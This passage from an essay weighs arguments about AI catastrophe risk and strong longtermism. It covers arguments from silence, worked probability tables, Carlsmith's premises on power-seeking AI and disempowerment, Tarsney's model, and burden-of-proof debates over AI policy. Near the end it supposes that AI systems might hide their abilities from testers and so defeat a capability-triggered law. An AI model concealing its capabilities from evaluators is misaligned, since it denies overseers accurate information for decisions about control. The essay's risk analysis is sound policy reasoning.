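Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that if a source covers a subject well enough, finding no good evidence for a claim there is good evidence that the claim is false. They think Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary during the Iraq war, was wrong to dismiss the lack of evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors had searched for the weapons, so their failure to find any was some evidence that Iraq had none.

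A refutation also has to reach the people evaluating the argument. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence must spread beyond whoever first finds it, the way a story passes from a reporter to a global news agency and then to national ones. If a computer scientist refutes one of Bostrom's premises in a seminar and nobody writes it up, an evaluator is unlikely to hear of it.

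Sources can also have reasons to keep quiet. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* models silence as resulting from a conflict between what a source wants its audience to believe and outside limits on what it may say. An engineer at an AI company might think the danger exaggerated but need the employer's permission to publish. The researchers Karnofsky heard about were worried about their reputations. In such cases, an evaluator learns more from the silence about the pressures on the source than about the argument.

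Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, use probability theory to show that, under certain conditions, the absence of an argument for a claim is a good argument against it. By this principle, the lack of a good argument that Bostrom's reasoning contains a fatal flaw counts in his favour. Sceptics who find the case for an AI catastrophe thin can use the same principle against him. Since it can help both sides, it can't settle much until someone estimates how hard people have looked for the missing arguments.

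Relying on coverage can also end a discussion too early. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, describes how people use coverage to justify dismissing surprising claims with minimal debate. This is sensible for a claim that the president is dead, but much less so for new claims that cross several fields, because existing communities cover such claims worst.

### Three questions from historians

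Historians have argued about silence for much longer, because they often have to decide whether something happened when an author whose work survives doesn't mention it. The philosopher Timothy McGrew gave arguments from silence a probabilistic form, which *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) applies to a Victorian dispute. McGrew asks three questions. If the event had happened, how likely is it that the author would have noticed it? If the author had noticed it, how likely is it that they would have recorded it? If they had recorded it, how likely is it that the record would have survived and that historians would know about it? Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the chance that historians would have a record of the event if it had happened.

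The result depends heavily on the answers. Suppose a historian starts out thinking it equally likely that the event did and didn't happen. If all three answers are 90 per cent, silence raises the probability that it didn't happen from 50 to 79 per cent. If all three are 67 per cent, which most people would call "likely", the probability stays below 60 per cent, so the argument from silence is weak.

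In Milstead's example, silence is weaker evidence. In 1874 Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, didn't know the gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own books are lost, so Cassels relied on the later historian Eusebius, who doesn't mention Papias referring to either gospel. For such a reference to reach us, Papias would have had to notice the gospels, write about them and have his writing survive, and Eusebius would have had to notice what Papias wrote, mention it and have his own writing survive. If each of these six steps had a 60 per cent chance of happening, the silence would hardly move a historian from even odds.

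An evaluator who reads in a survey article that "no expert has refuted Bostrom" is in much the same position as Cassels. A refutation reaches the evaluator only if an expert finds the flaw and publishes it, and the survey writer then reads the paper, understands it and mentions it. Karnofsky's evidence about what his friends' colleagues hadn't said was also second-hand.

### A worked example

A similar calculation applies to a flaw in an argument about the far future. The flaw becomes known if a qualified person looks for it, finds it and publishes it, and other people notice the publication. The probabilities below are made up, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

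| | Weak coverage | Good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified person looks | 60% | 95% |
| That person finds the flaw | 50% | 80% |
| That person publishes it | 60% | 90% |
| Other people notice | 80% | 95% |
| **The flaw surfaces** | **14%** | **65%** |

With weak coverage, a flawed argument has an 86 per cent chance of drawing no strong refutation. A sound argument will usually draw none either, but people sometimes mistake a bad objection for a strong refutation. If that happens to 2 per cent of sound arguments, the likelihood ratio for the absence of a refutation is 0.98/0.86, or about 1.1, and an evaluator who gave the argument a 20 per cent chance of being sound should now give it about 22 per cent.

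With good coverage, the ratio is 0.98/0.35, or 2.8, and the same evaluator should go from 20 per cent to about 41. That is a real update, but even an argument that has survived this much scrutiny is still more likely than not to be flawed. (Its conclusion could be true anyway, because people can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning.)

Fixing a single weak step doesn't help much. If qualified people were certain to find the flaw whenever they looked, and nothing else in the left-hand column changed, the evaluator would reach only about 26 per cent.

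The number of critics matters more, provided they are independent. If ten people each had a separate 14 per cent chance of exposing a flaw, at least one would expose it 79 per cent of the time. If none did, an evaluator who had given the argument a 20 per cent chance of being sound would raise that to about 54 per cent. But ten computer scientists will probably all miss the same mistake about ethics, and a hundred of them could miss a flaw in a step that no field covers. The evaluator therefore shouldn't multiply their chances of failure as though they were independent.

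Coverage of Bostrom's argument was probably close to the weak column in 2014 and has improved a great deal since. Far more people know the argument, and AI companies would welcome a convincing refutation. Finding a flaw is still the hardest step because the most important premises are about machines nobody has built. Philosophers have examined the moral premises of strong longtermism carefully, but most economists have never heard of it, so the lack of refutations from economists is very little evidence in its favor.

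### How often philosophers refute anything

The table is based on the assumption that people who notice a published flaw will recognise it as a refutation. That rarely happens in philosophy. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in his *Philosophical Papers* (1983) that philosophical theories are never, or hardly ever, refuted conclusively. He allowed that Kurt Gödel and Edmund Gettier might have done it. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, which ended the hope of a complete formal basis for mathematics. Gettier showed in 1963 that a person can have a justified true belief without having knowledge.

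Even Gettier's result depended on people noticing that cases like his were a refutation. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. The man has a true belief about the time, and arguably a justified one, but he doesn't know the time. Russell was one of the most famous philosophers in the world, yet hardly anyone treated his clock as the refutation that Gettier's cases later became.

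If Lewis is right, the lack of a conclusive refutation is very weak evidence for a philosophical premise. Suppose critics conclusively refute 2 per cent of false philosophical theories and no true ones. The absence of a refutation then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.98, which raises an evaluator's credence in a theory from 20 per cent to 20.3 per cent. Anyone who points out that nobody has refuted the second premise of strong longtermism, that all consequences matter equally whenever they occur, could say the same of most of the theories that contradict it.

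Lewis added that a theory survives its refutation "at a price". Even when no objection is decisive, an evaluator can keep track of what defenders must accept to save the theory, which is more useful than looking for a refutation. Defenders of strong longtermism, for example, can answer the objection about tiny probabilities of enormous benefits by accepting that people should sometimes stake everything on them. That saves the theory, but many people will think it is too much to accept.

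Errors are easier to settle in mathematics than in arguments about the far future, because experts usually agree that something is an error once someone points it out. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and within months a colleague checking it had found a gap. Nobody disputed the gap, and Wiles and a former student repaired it the following year. But even in mathematics, an argument can go unrefuted for years and still be wrong. Alfred Kempe's supposed proof that four colours are enough for any map stood from 1879 until 1890, when Percy Heawood found the mistake.

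Some parts of both arguments are mathematical, such as Bostrom's growth equation and the arithmetic of expected lives. Anyone with the right training can check them, so a lack of objections is better evidence for a calculation than for an ethical principle or a forecast.

### Rejecting an argument without refuting it

Many people reject these arguments without saying what is wrong with them. In his essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than almost anything else. When Karnofsky tried out similar ideas on his friends, they generally thought the ideas seemed "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly."

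Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and writer, defended this reaction in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO is coming in two years and that humanity must prepare. After an hour's conversation, their case seems irrefutable. The "inside view" judges the argument by its content. The "outside view" judges the visitors by how they look and behave. They live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so they are obviously a cult. Cegłowski thought AI risk looked just as bad from outside, because its believers promised godlike beings and immortality, said the end was near, and needed money.

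Cegłowski also gave reasons to doubt the argument itself. His lighter examples suggested that intelligence doesn't guarantee control over others or a desire for it. Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, the Australian army lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s, and Cegłowski's most brilliant roommate had no wish to conquer anything and spent his time playing video games. More seriously, he argued that intelligence belongs to whole civilisations more than to single minds, so Intel's best chip designer, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a chip. Grace later made much the same point with her example of a genius in the Stone Age.

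MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) accepts that looking like a crank is evidence against someone, but argues that this evidence stops mattering once a listener has heard the person's arguments. If one odd-looking person has no good reason to expect UFOs in Greenland and another has good reasons to expect human-level AI, a listener can tell them apart by their reasons and ignore how they look.

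This reply is right for listeners who can judge the reasons. A buyer who has inspected a used car can ignore the salesman's cheap suit, but only if the buyer knows how to inspect a car. But Cegłowski worried that clever people can make bad arguments sound good, and that he was easy to persuade. Late-night radio shows about UFOs used to frighten him so much that he would pull over under a streetlight.

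He found support in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and thought he was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and thought they were obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were equally convincing but contradicted each other. He realised that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that subject. If false arguments convince him as easily as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should stick with what he believed before. He now trusts the professors on ancient history.

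That last step isn't possible for the far future, because no professor is an expert on the whole question. An evaluator who decides to ignore persuasive arguments still needs an earlier opinion to fall back on, and "nothing like this has ever happened" is also an argument with weak points. Alexander himself uses the strategy sparingly. He recommends it for notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about, and he evidently doesn't count AI among them, since he is now one of the best-known people warning about it.

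The most serious objection to this strategy is that it would dismiss true warnings along with false ones. Alexander concedes that people who never learn to distrust clever arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but says they are also the only people who can discover that something basic is wrong. Cegłowski's opening example also supports the other side. Before the first atomic bomb test, somebody asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and physicists answered the question by calculation. They could do this because they understood the nuclear reactions well, and we have no such understanding of superintelligence. But nobody suggested ignoring the question because it sounded apocalyptic.

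People who reject a persuasive argument without being able to refute it are sometimes right, and so are people who follow one to an unpopular conclusion. Jeremy Bentham impressed Karnofsky by using fairly simple reasoning to reach conclusions that many of his contemporaries found repugnant, including equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. A law student commenting on Alexander's essay gave a contrasting example, *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Lawyers and scientists of the time had arguments for it that sounded very convincing, and the only dissenting justice, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. Nobody has counted how often each group is right, and famous cases are a poor sample because people remember the thinkers who turned out to be right.

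The lack of a refutation is also harder to interpret when experts think a claim is too silly to answer, because a false claim can then go without a proper refutation for a very long time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander recalls reading as a teenager that divers had found the ruins of Atlantis, then looking for what sceptics had to say. He found jokes, accusations of racism, and the remark that no mainstream historian believed it. Atlantis wasn't real, but a curious reader would have struggled to find out what was wrong with the evidence for it.

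An evaluator can take a strange argument seriously without believing it. The philosopher Michael Veber has recently defended following the argument wherever it leads, as an answer to people who dismiss evidence because it conflicts with what they think they know. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) makes the weaker claim that a simple, logical argument with surprising implications and no clear flaws generally deserves serious attention until someone finds a flaw. In the longer account, he adds that it would still be unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seems logical and has no obvious flaws. Examining an argument commits an evaluator to less than believing it does, so it can require much less evidence.

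### Does publicity draw out refutations?

By 2021 Karnofsky was defending a bigger claim, that AI could make this the most important century in human history. He and his colleagues had first tried describing the idea to AI researchers and economists, but they couldn't state it precisely enough for anyone to refute it. So they wrote detailed reports and paid for reviews, and he thought the idea survived. But people with devastating objections might have found it too silly to bother with. Karnofsky therefore wanted to make the hypothesis better known, more widely accepted and more influential, so that it would get more critical scrutiny. He cited Cunningham's Law, the internet saying that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He said that spreading the idea would be the best next step even if his only aim were to find out that it was false.

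The history of *Superintelligence* partly supports Karnofsky. MIRI had been making similar arguments for years with little response, but after Bostrom's book became famous, Davis reviewed it within months, Cegłowski gave his talk two years later, and philosophers were soon writing papers about it. Karnofsky also has a good reply to people who want to wait for an expert consensus. If everyone ignored every hypothesis that lacked a consensus, it is hard to see how any new truth could gain acceptance.

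But Cunningham's Law works best when somebody already knows the right answer and can easily show it. If you post the wrong date for a battle, someone will soon correct you. Nobody knows the chance of a machine takeover, so people respond to a wrong estimate with other estimates, and readers can't tell which is right.

Publicity also brings in supporters, donors and people who build careers on the idea. Karnofsky noticed this himself in 2015, when the attention that followed *Superintelligence*, including a large gift from Elon Musk, made him wonder whether the cause still needed his money. Some of these supporters may look for flaws, but they have reasons to hope they don't find any. If a hypothesis becomes "more widely accepted" before anyone has tested it properly and then turns out to be false, it will have misled a lot of people.

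Critics need a precise statement of the argument and a reason to spend time on it. Karnofsky's reports did a lot to provide the statement. Wide acceptance of the argument gives critics a reason to respond, but so does paying them, which doesn't require the public to accept the argument first.

In the worked example, publicity mainly makes it more likely that a qualified person looks and that others notice the result. Raising those two probabilities from the weak column to the good one gives a flaw a 27 per cent chance of surfacing, and silence would then raise an evaluator's confidence in the argument from 20 per cent to about 25. Paying capable specialists to search for flaws, and promising to publish whatever they find, mainly makes it more likely that a flaw is found and published. Raising only those two probabilities gives a flaw a 35 per cent chance of surfacing, and silence would raise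 the evaluator's confidence to about 27 per cent. Doing both gives the full 41 per cent chance of surfacing. So Karnofsky had a reasonable way to attract critics, but silence after a publicity campaign would be much stronger evidence if somebody had also paid for a serious search.

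## Reaching a probability and acting without agreement

A donor or minister who has read the surveys, test results and criticisms still has to decide what to do. They need a probability, or at least a range, and the several honest ways to estimate one don't all give the same answer.

### Multiplying the premises

To estimate the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six premises:

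| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. His note about the change has no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had reconsidered. A moderate change would have been enough, such as raising both of the 40 per cent figures to 56.

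Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. The difference between his 5 per cent and someone else's 7 therefore means little.

A long chain of premises can push an estimate too low, most obviously when people forget that each step assumes the earlier ones. Carlsmith gave the fourth premise 65 per cent because, if the second and third are true, people are probably building systems that would seek power but are still tempting to use. A reader who forgets this might ask how likely AI is to cause $1 trillion of damage in today's world, and say 20 per cent. If the reader also gives the fifth premise 10 per cent, the total drops to 0.4 per cent, even though the reader has found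 no flaw in the argument.

The number of steps also affects the estimate, because people are reluctant to say that anything is 98 per cent likely. If they give every step 90 per cent, six steps multiply to 53 per cent and twelve to 28 per cent, so an author can nearly halve the estimate by splitting the same argument into twice as many steps.

A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. Suppose Carlsmith's premises fail 95 per cent of the time, and 2 per cent of those cases end in an AI takeover anyway. That adds 1.9 percentage points to the original 5 per cent, for a total of about 7 per cent. Carlsmith would have added a point or two for such cases.

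Vivid stories make events seem more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together could not be more likely than the break alone. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey made a similar mistake when they gave a higher probability to extinction from loss of control than to extinction from AI in general.

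Carlsmith also worried about this. His scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions generally turn out wrong. He discussed it most with his friends and colleagues, who were much more worried about AI than most people.

An evaluator can look for these biases by dividing the argument into different premises. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. He also reversed the premises, so that each described a way for things to go well, and got about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He admitted that these checks were weak because he was already used to his first set of numbers. A better check would be to give the versions to different people, or to have an evaluator write down a probability for the conclusion before seeing any list of premises. If that direct estimate is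 15 per cent and the product of the premises' probabilities is 1 per cent, at least one of the two figures needs explaining.

People can also disagree about how to handle uncertainty about the inputs. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, treats the premise probabilities as wide ranges, calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent, and argues that "means are misleading". Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent, depending on facts nobody knows yet. The average is about 10 per cent, which is far from both possibilities. Bates is right that the average hides how valuable it would be to find out which figure is correct. But someone who has to act before finding out faces a risk of about 10 per cent, so the average is the right number to use for that decision.

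### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Even a careful product of probabilities is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, it really gives the chance of the disaster if the report's reasoning is sound. With *X* for the disaster and *A* for "the argument is sound", the probability a reader needs is

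P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In their example, the reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The overall probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a serious flaw.

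Putting the chance that an argument is flawed at only one in a thousand is generous to human reasoning. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

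The same problem came up when people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure may be correct if the physics is right, but nobody can be nearly that sure of the physics, so the figure hardly affects how worried a judge should be.

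The formula can lower an estimate as well as raise it:

| | Reassuring argument | Alarming argument |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the argument is sound | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance that it is sound | 90% | 20% |
| Risk if it isn't sound | 5% | 1% |
| **Overall risk** | **0.6%** | **11%** |

For the reassuring argument, the sum is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. For the alarming one, it is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%.

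The first answer depends mostly on the 5 per cent, the reader's fallback estimate if the argument turned out to be worthless. A reader whose fallback was 0.2 per cent would get only 0.11 per cent. So two people can fully agree about a safety argument and still reach very different estimates. The second answer depends almost entirely on whether the argument is sound. If a long, well-funded search for flaws found none, and the reader's confidence in the argument rose from 20 to 41 per cent as in the earlier example, the overall risk estimate would rise to about 21 per cent.

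Here "sound" means that the reasoning gives the right probability, not that the disaster will happen. Carlsmith's 5 per cent already includes his doubts about whether alignment is difficult, so giving the argument a low chance of being sound because of those doubts would count them twice. The chance that the argument is unsound covers only the possibility that he forgot something, used a word in two senses, or misjudged the probabilities.

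Ord and colleagues suggest dividing this possibility into three parts. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may not fit the problem, or somebody may have made an error in the calculations:

P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

For an asteroid, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, and the model is a list of positions, speeds and masses. The calculations in Bostrom's argument are easy to check, and most of the doubt is about the theory and the model, such as whether "effort divided by difficulty" usefully describes how an AI system improves. An evaluator who gave the theory 60 per cent and the model 50 per cent could not put the soundness of the growth argument above 30 per cent, even if the arithmetic were perfect.

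A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it could succeed where the first fails. If two independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 per cent. But if both rely on an assumption that has an 8 per cent chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least 8 per cent. So it's important to check what arguments have in common before counting them, just as it is with experts who learned their views from the same few books.

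### How fast our influence fades

The case for strong longtermism needs the same treatment, and here the doubtful step is whether anything people do now will still make a difference in the distant future. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds a model of this. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce existential risk, and its benefits depend on four things:

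- *p*, how much the money raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years
- *v*, how much value a surviving civilisation produces each year
- *r*, the yearly rate of what he calls nullifying events
- whether people ever settle other stars

A nullifying event is anything that makes it irrelevant whether the money worked. For example, civilisation might survive the next thousand years and then destroy itself, or it might die out and another intelligent species might evolve to take its place. If such events occur at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so the influence of today's choices fades exponentially.

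If people stay on Earth, the expected benefit is roughly

*p* × *v* / *r*

Tarsney chose numbers unfavorable to longtermists. He assumed that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, the chance of surviving would rise by only 1 percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He set *v* at six billion healthy years of life per year. The benefit is then 0.00012/*r* healthy years, which exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or one nullifying event every 83 million years.

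Settling other stars makes the requirement much easier to meet. In Tarsney's second model, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. Exponential decay eventually outweighs cubic growth, but an enormous number of people may have lived by then. In this model, *r* has to be below about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years.

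The table shows how many times as much good the long-term option does as the health programmes:

| Rate of nullifying events | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 years | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| One per 10,000 years | 0.0001 | 3 |
| One per 100,000 years | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| One per million years | 0.01 | 47 million |

A permanent extinction risk of 10 per cent per century corresponds roughly to the first row. Someone who expects that risk should choose the health programmes on these numbers, which fits Thorstad's point that a long future has to be a safe one. But less pessimistic inputs can reverse the result. If *p* is 10⁻¹⁰ and the future solar system holds a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the long-term option is better even without settling the stars, provided nullifying events happen less often than about once every 170 years.

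Nobody knows which row or column is right, so someone who maximises expected value has to average over them. If an evaluator gives the bottom right-hand cell a probability of only 0.1 per cent and thinks the money is otherwise useless, the average is still 47,000 times the value of the health programmes. Tarsney also describes a future in which computers around each star run simulated minds, with room for 10²⁵ happy lives per star instead of 300 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of that future would usually dominate the calculation.

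This is why allowing for error does little to weaken the case for strong longtermism. Cutting a forecast from 50 per cent to 11 per cent changes what a government should do, but dividing an advantage of 47 million by five still leaves more than nine million. Tarsney concludes that the longtermist case looks robust for people who are willing to base their choices on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. For everyone else, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious, such as a low rate of nullifying events. I don't think someone who refuses to let the bottom right-hand cell decide everything is making a mathematical mistake, but they should explain which probabilities are too small to count.

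The model also assumes that the money lowers the risk of extinction. If a project has a 49 per cent chance of raising that risk by as much as it was meant to lower it, its expected benefit is only 2 per cent of the original estimate. Greaves and MacAskill have compared our position to that of would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the violent spread of Christianity without thinking of the benefits of science.

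### Whether to wait for agreement

Karnofsky thinks people should act on the possibility that this is the most important century without waiting for experts to reach a consensus. He compares the arrival of transformative AI to a slower pandemic with higher stakes, in which every extra year of preparation is valuable. He also asks readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science didn't exist yet. Spending decades building the field before cutting any emissions would then be a very bad idea.

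Karnofsky accepts that acting early has downsides, but he would rather risk fooling himself than fail to act when the stakes are highest. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on what people do when they have fooled themselves. If a government bans a useful technology because of a false theory, everyone bears the loss, whereas a foundation that wastes a grant on one loses its own money.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio argues that people who aren't worried bear the burden of proof and need very strong evidence, because nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI behave as intended and the stakes are enormous. He adds that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up, and nobody can say when the dangerous systems will arrive. He thinks slightly delaying a cure for cancer is better than running a serious risk of everyone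 dying.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, place the burden of proof on the forecaster. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing like human extinction from AI has happened before. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, using the many small impacts they have seen to work out how often large ones should occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, and they call estimates made this way "feelings dressed up as numbers".

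They don't think a good track record helps either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Reliably showing that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts on one standard scoring rule and about a trillion on another. So a forecaster could exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

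This is a strong objection to treating 1 per cent as a measurement. It matters less for judging whether the risk is closer to 1 per cent or 30 per cent, since ordinary scores do detect errors of that size on ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. That applies to the formula for argument error too, because its fallback figure is a guess.

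Their main point is that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI development has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. They also think such restrictions are unnecessary and likely to make the risk worse. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast the subject. I think the reader had a point, because saying that a policy would raise the risk of extinction requires a forecast as much as saying that it would lower it.

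Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare and distant events can be useful to policymakers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument using the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them, and NASA's managers still had to decide whether to proceed. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and decision-makers have to compare it with the others using whatever rough probabilities exist.

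Kapoor and Narayanan's position has since become harder to place at either extreme. In November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, the three called advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They still think society will change more slowly than the technology because people and organisations adapt slowly. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

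Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want to test for it to give people early warning. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on messier ones. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, so others could see if this view turns out to be wrong. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent could support most of this programme.

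### What each measure needs

Bengio and his critics are partly arguing about different things. He asks what it would take to stop worrying, and they ask what it would take to restrict people's freedom. A single burden of proof can't suit both, because the cost of being wrong is so different. It makes more sense to take a particular measure and work out how high the probability has to be before the measure is worth its cost:

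break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk it removes × loss from a catastrophe)

Take Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion of AI safety work would prevent 1 per cent of AI catastrophes, and suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. At $4,000 per life, the same money would save 250,000 lives through bednets. The break-even probability is therefore

250,000 / (0.01 × 8 billion) ≈ 0.3%

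At Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent, the safety work would save 16 times as many lives as bednets. At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, it would do slightly better than bednets, and at Thorstad's one in five million, it would save 16 people. These figures exclude future generations, so a person who rejects strong longtermism can still have a good reason to fund the work. But the 1 per cent is a guess. If the true figure is a tenth of that, the break-even probability rises to 3 per cent.

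Now suppose governments stop the most advanced AI development for ten years, and that this removes a tenth of the risk but delays medical advances that would have saved two million lives a year. The delay would lose 20 million lives, so the break-even probability is 2.5 per cent. But if there is a 40 per cent chance that the ban backfires and raises the risk by a tenth instead, perhaps by moving the work to less careful developers, the ban can be expected to remove only 2 per cent of the risk. The break-even probability then rises to 12.5 per cent. To justify a measure like this, the evaluator needs a fairly high estimate of the danger and good evidence about the measure's effects.

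Other measures are much easier to agree on, because they would be useful even if the catastrophe never came:

| Measure | Benefit if the catastrophic risk is negligible | How high an estimate it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious AI accidents | Companies learn from ordinary faults | Very low |
| Better computer security | Less theft and fraud | Very low |
| Preparing for pandemics | Fewer deaths from natural diseases | Very low |
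| Research on controlling AI systems | More reliable products | Low |
| Restricting the release of open models | Some reduction in misuse, at a cost to legitimate users | Moderate, with evidence that it works |
| Stopping advanced AI development | Little, and people lose the benefits | High, with evidence that it won't backfire |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, which would cover most of the first four rows. The reader who questioned their confidence also asked whether policies shouldn't be helpful if the risk is high. Accident reports and better passwords may be excellent policies and still barely slow down a superintelligence. Someone who puts the risk at 30 per cent has no reason to oppose these policies, but should think they aren't enough.

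People who disagree about the probability can sometimes agree on a conditional rule. For example, a government could prepare a strict law now and bring it into force only if independent testers find that an AI system can carry out AI research without human help. A sceptic who thinks that is very unlikely expects the law to impose almost no burden. A worried person gets the years of preparation that Bengio says laws require. Both have to agree beforehand on the test and who runs it, because otherwise the sceptic will be strongly tempted to dismiss the result as an artefact of the benchmark.

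A rule like this depends on a warning coming in time. If systems can hide their abilities from testers, or if progress speeds up sharply once AI does most of the research, the law may take effect too late. The worried person therefore has reason to ask for a low threshold, and the sceptic has reason to ask for the restriction to lapse unless later tests confirm the danger.
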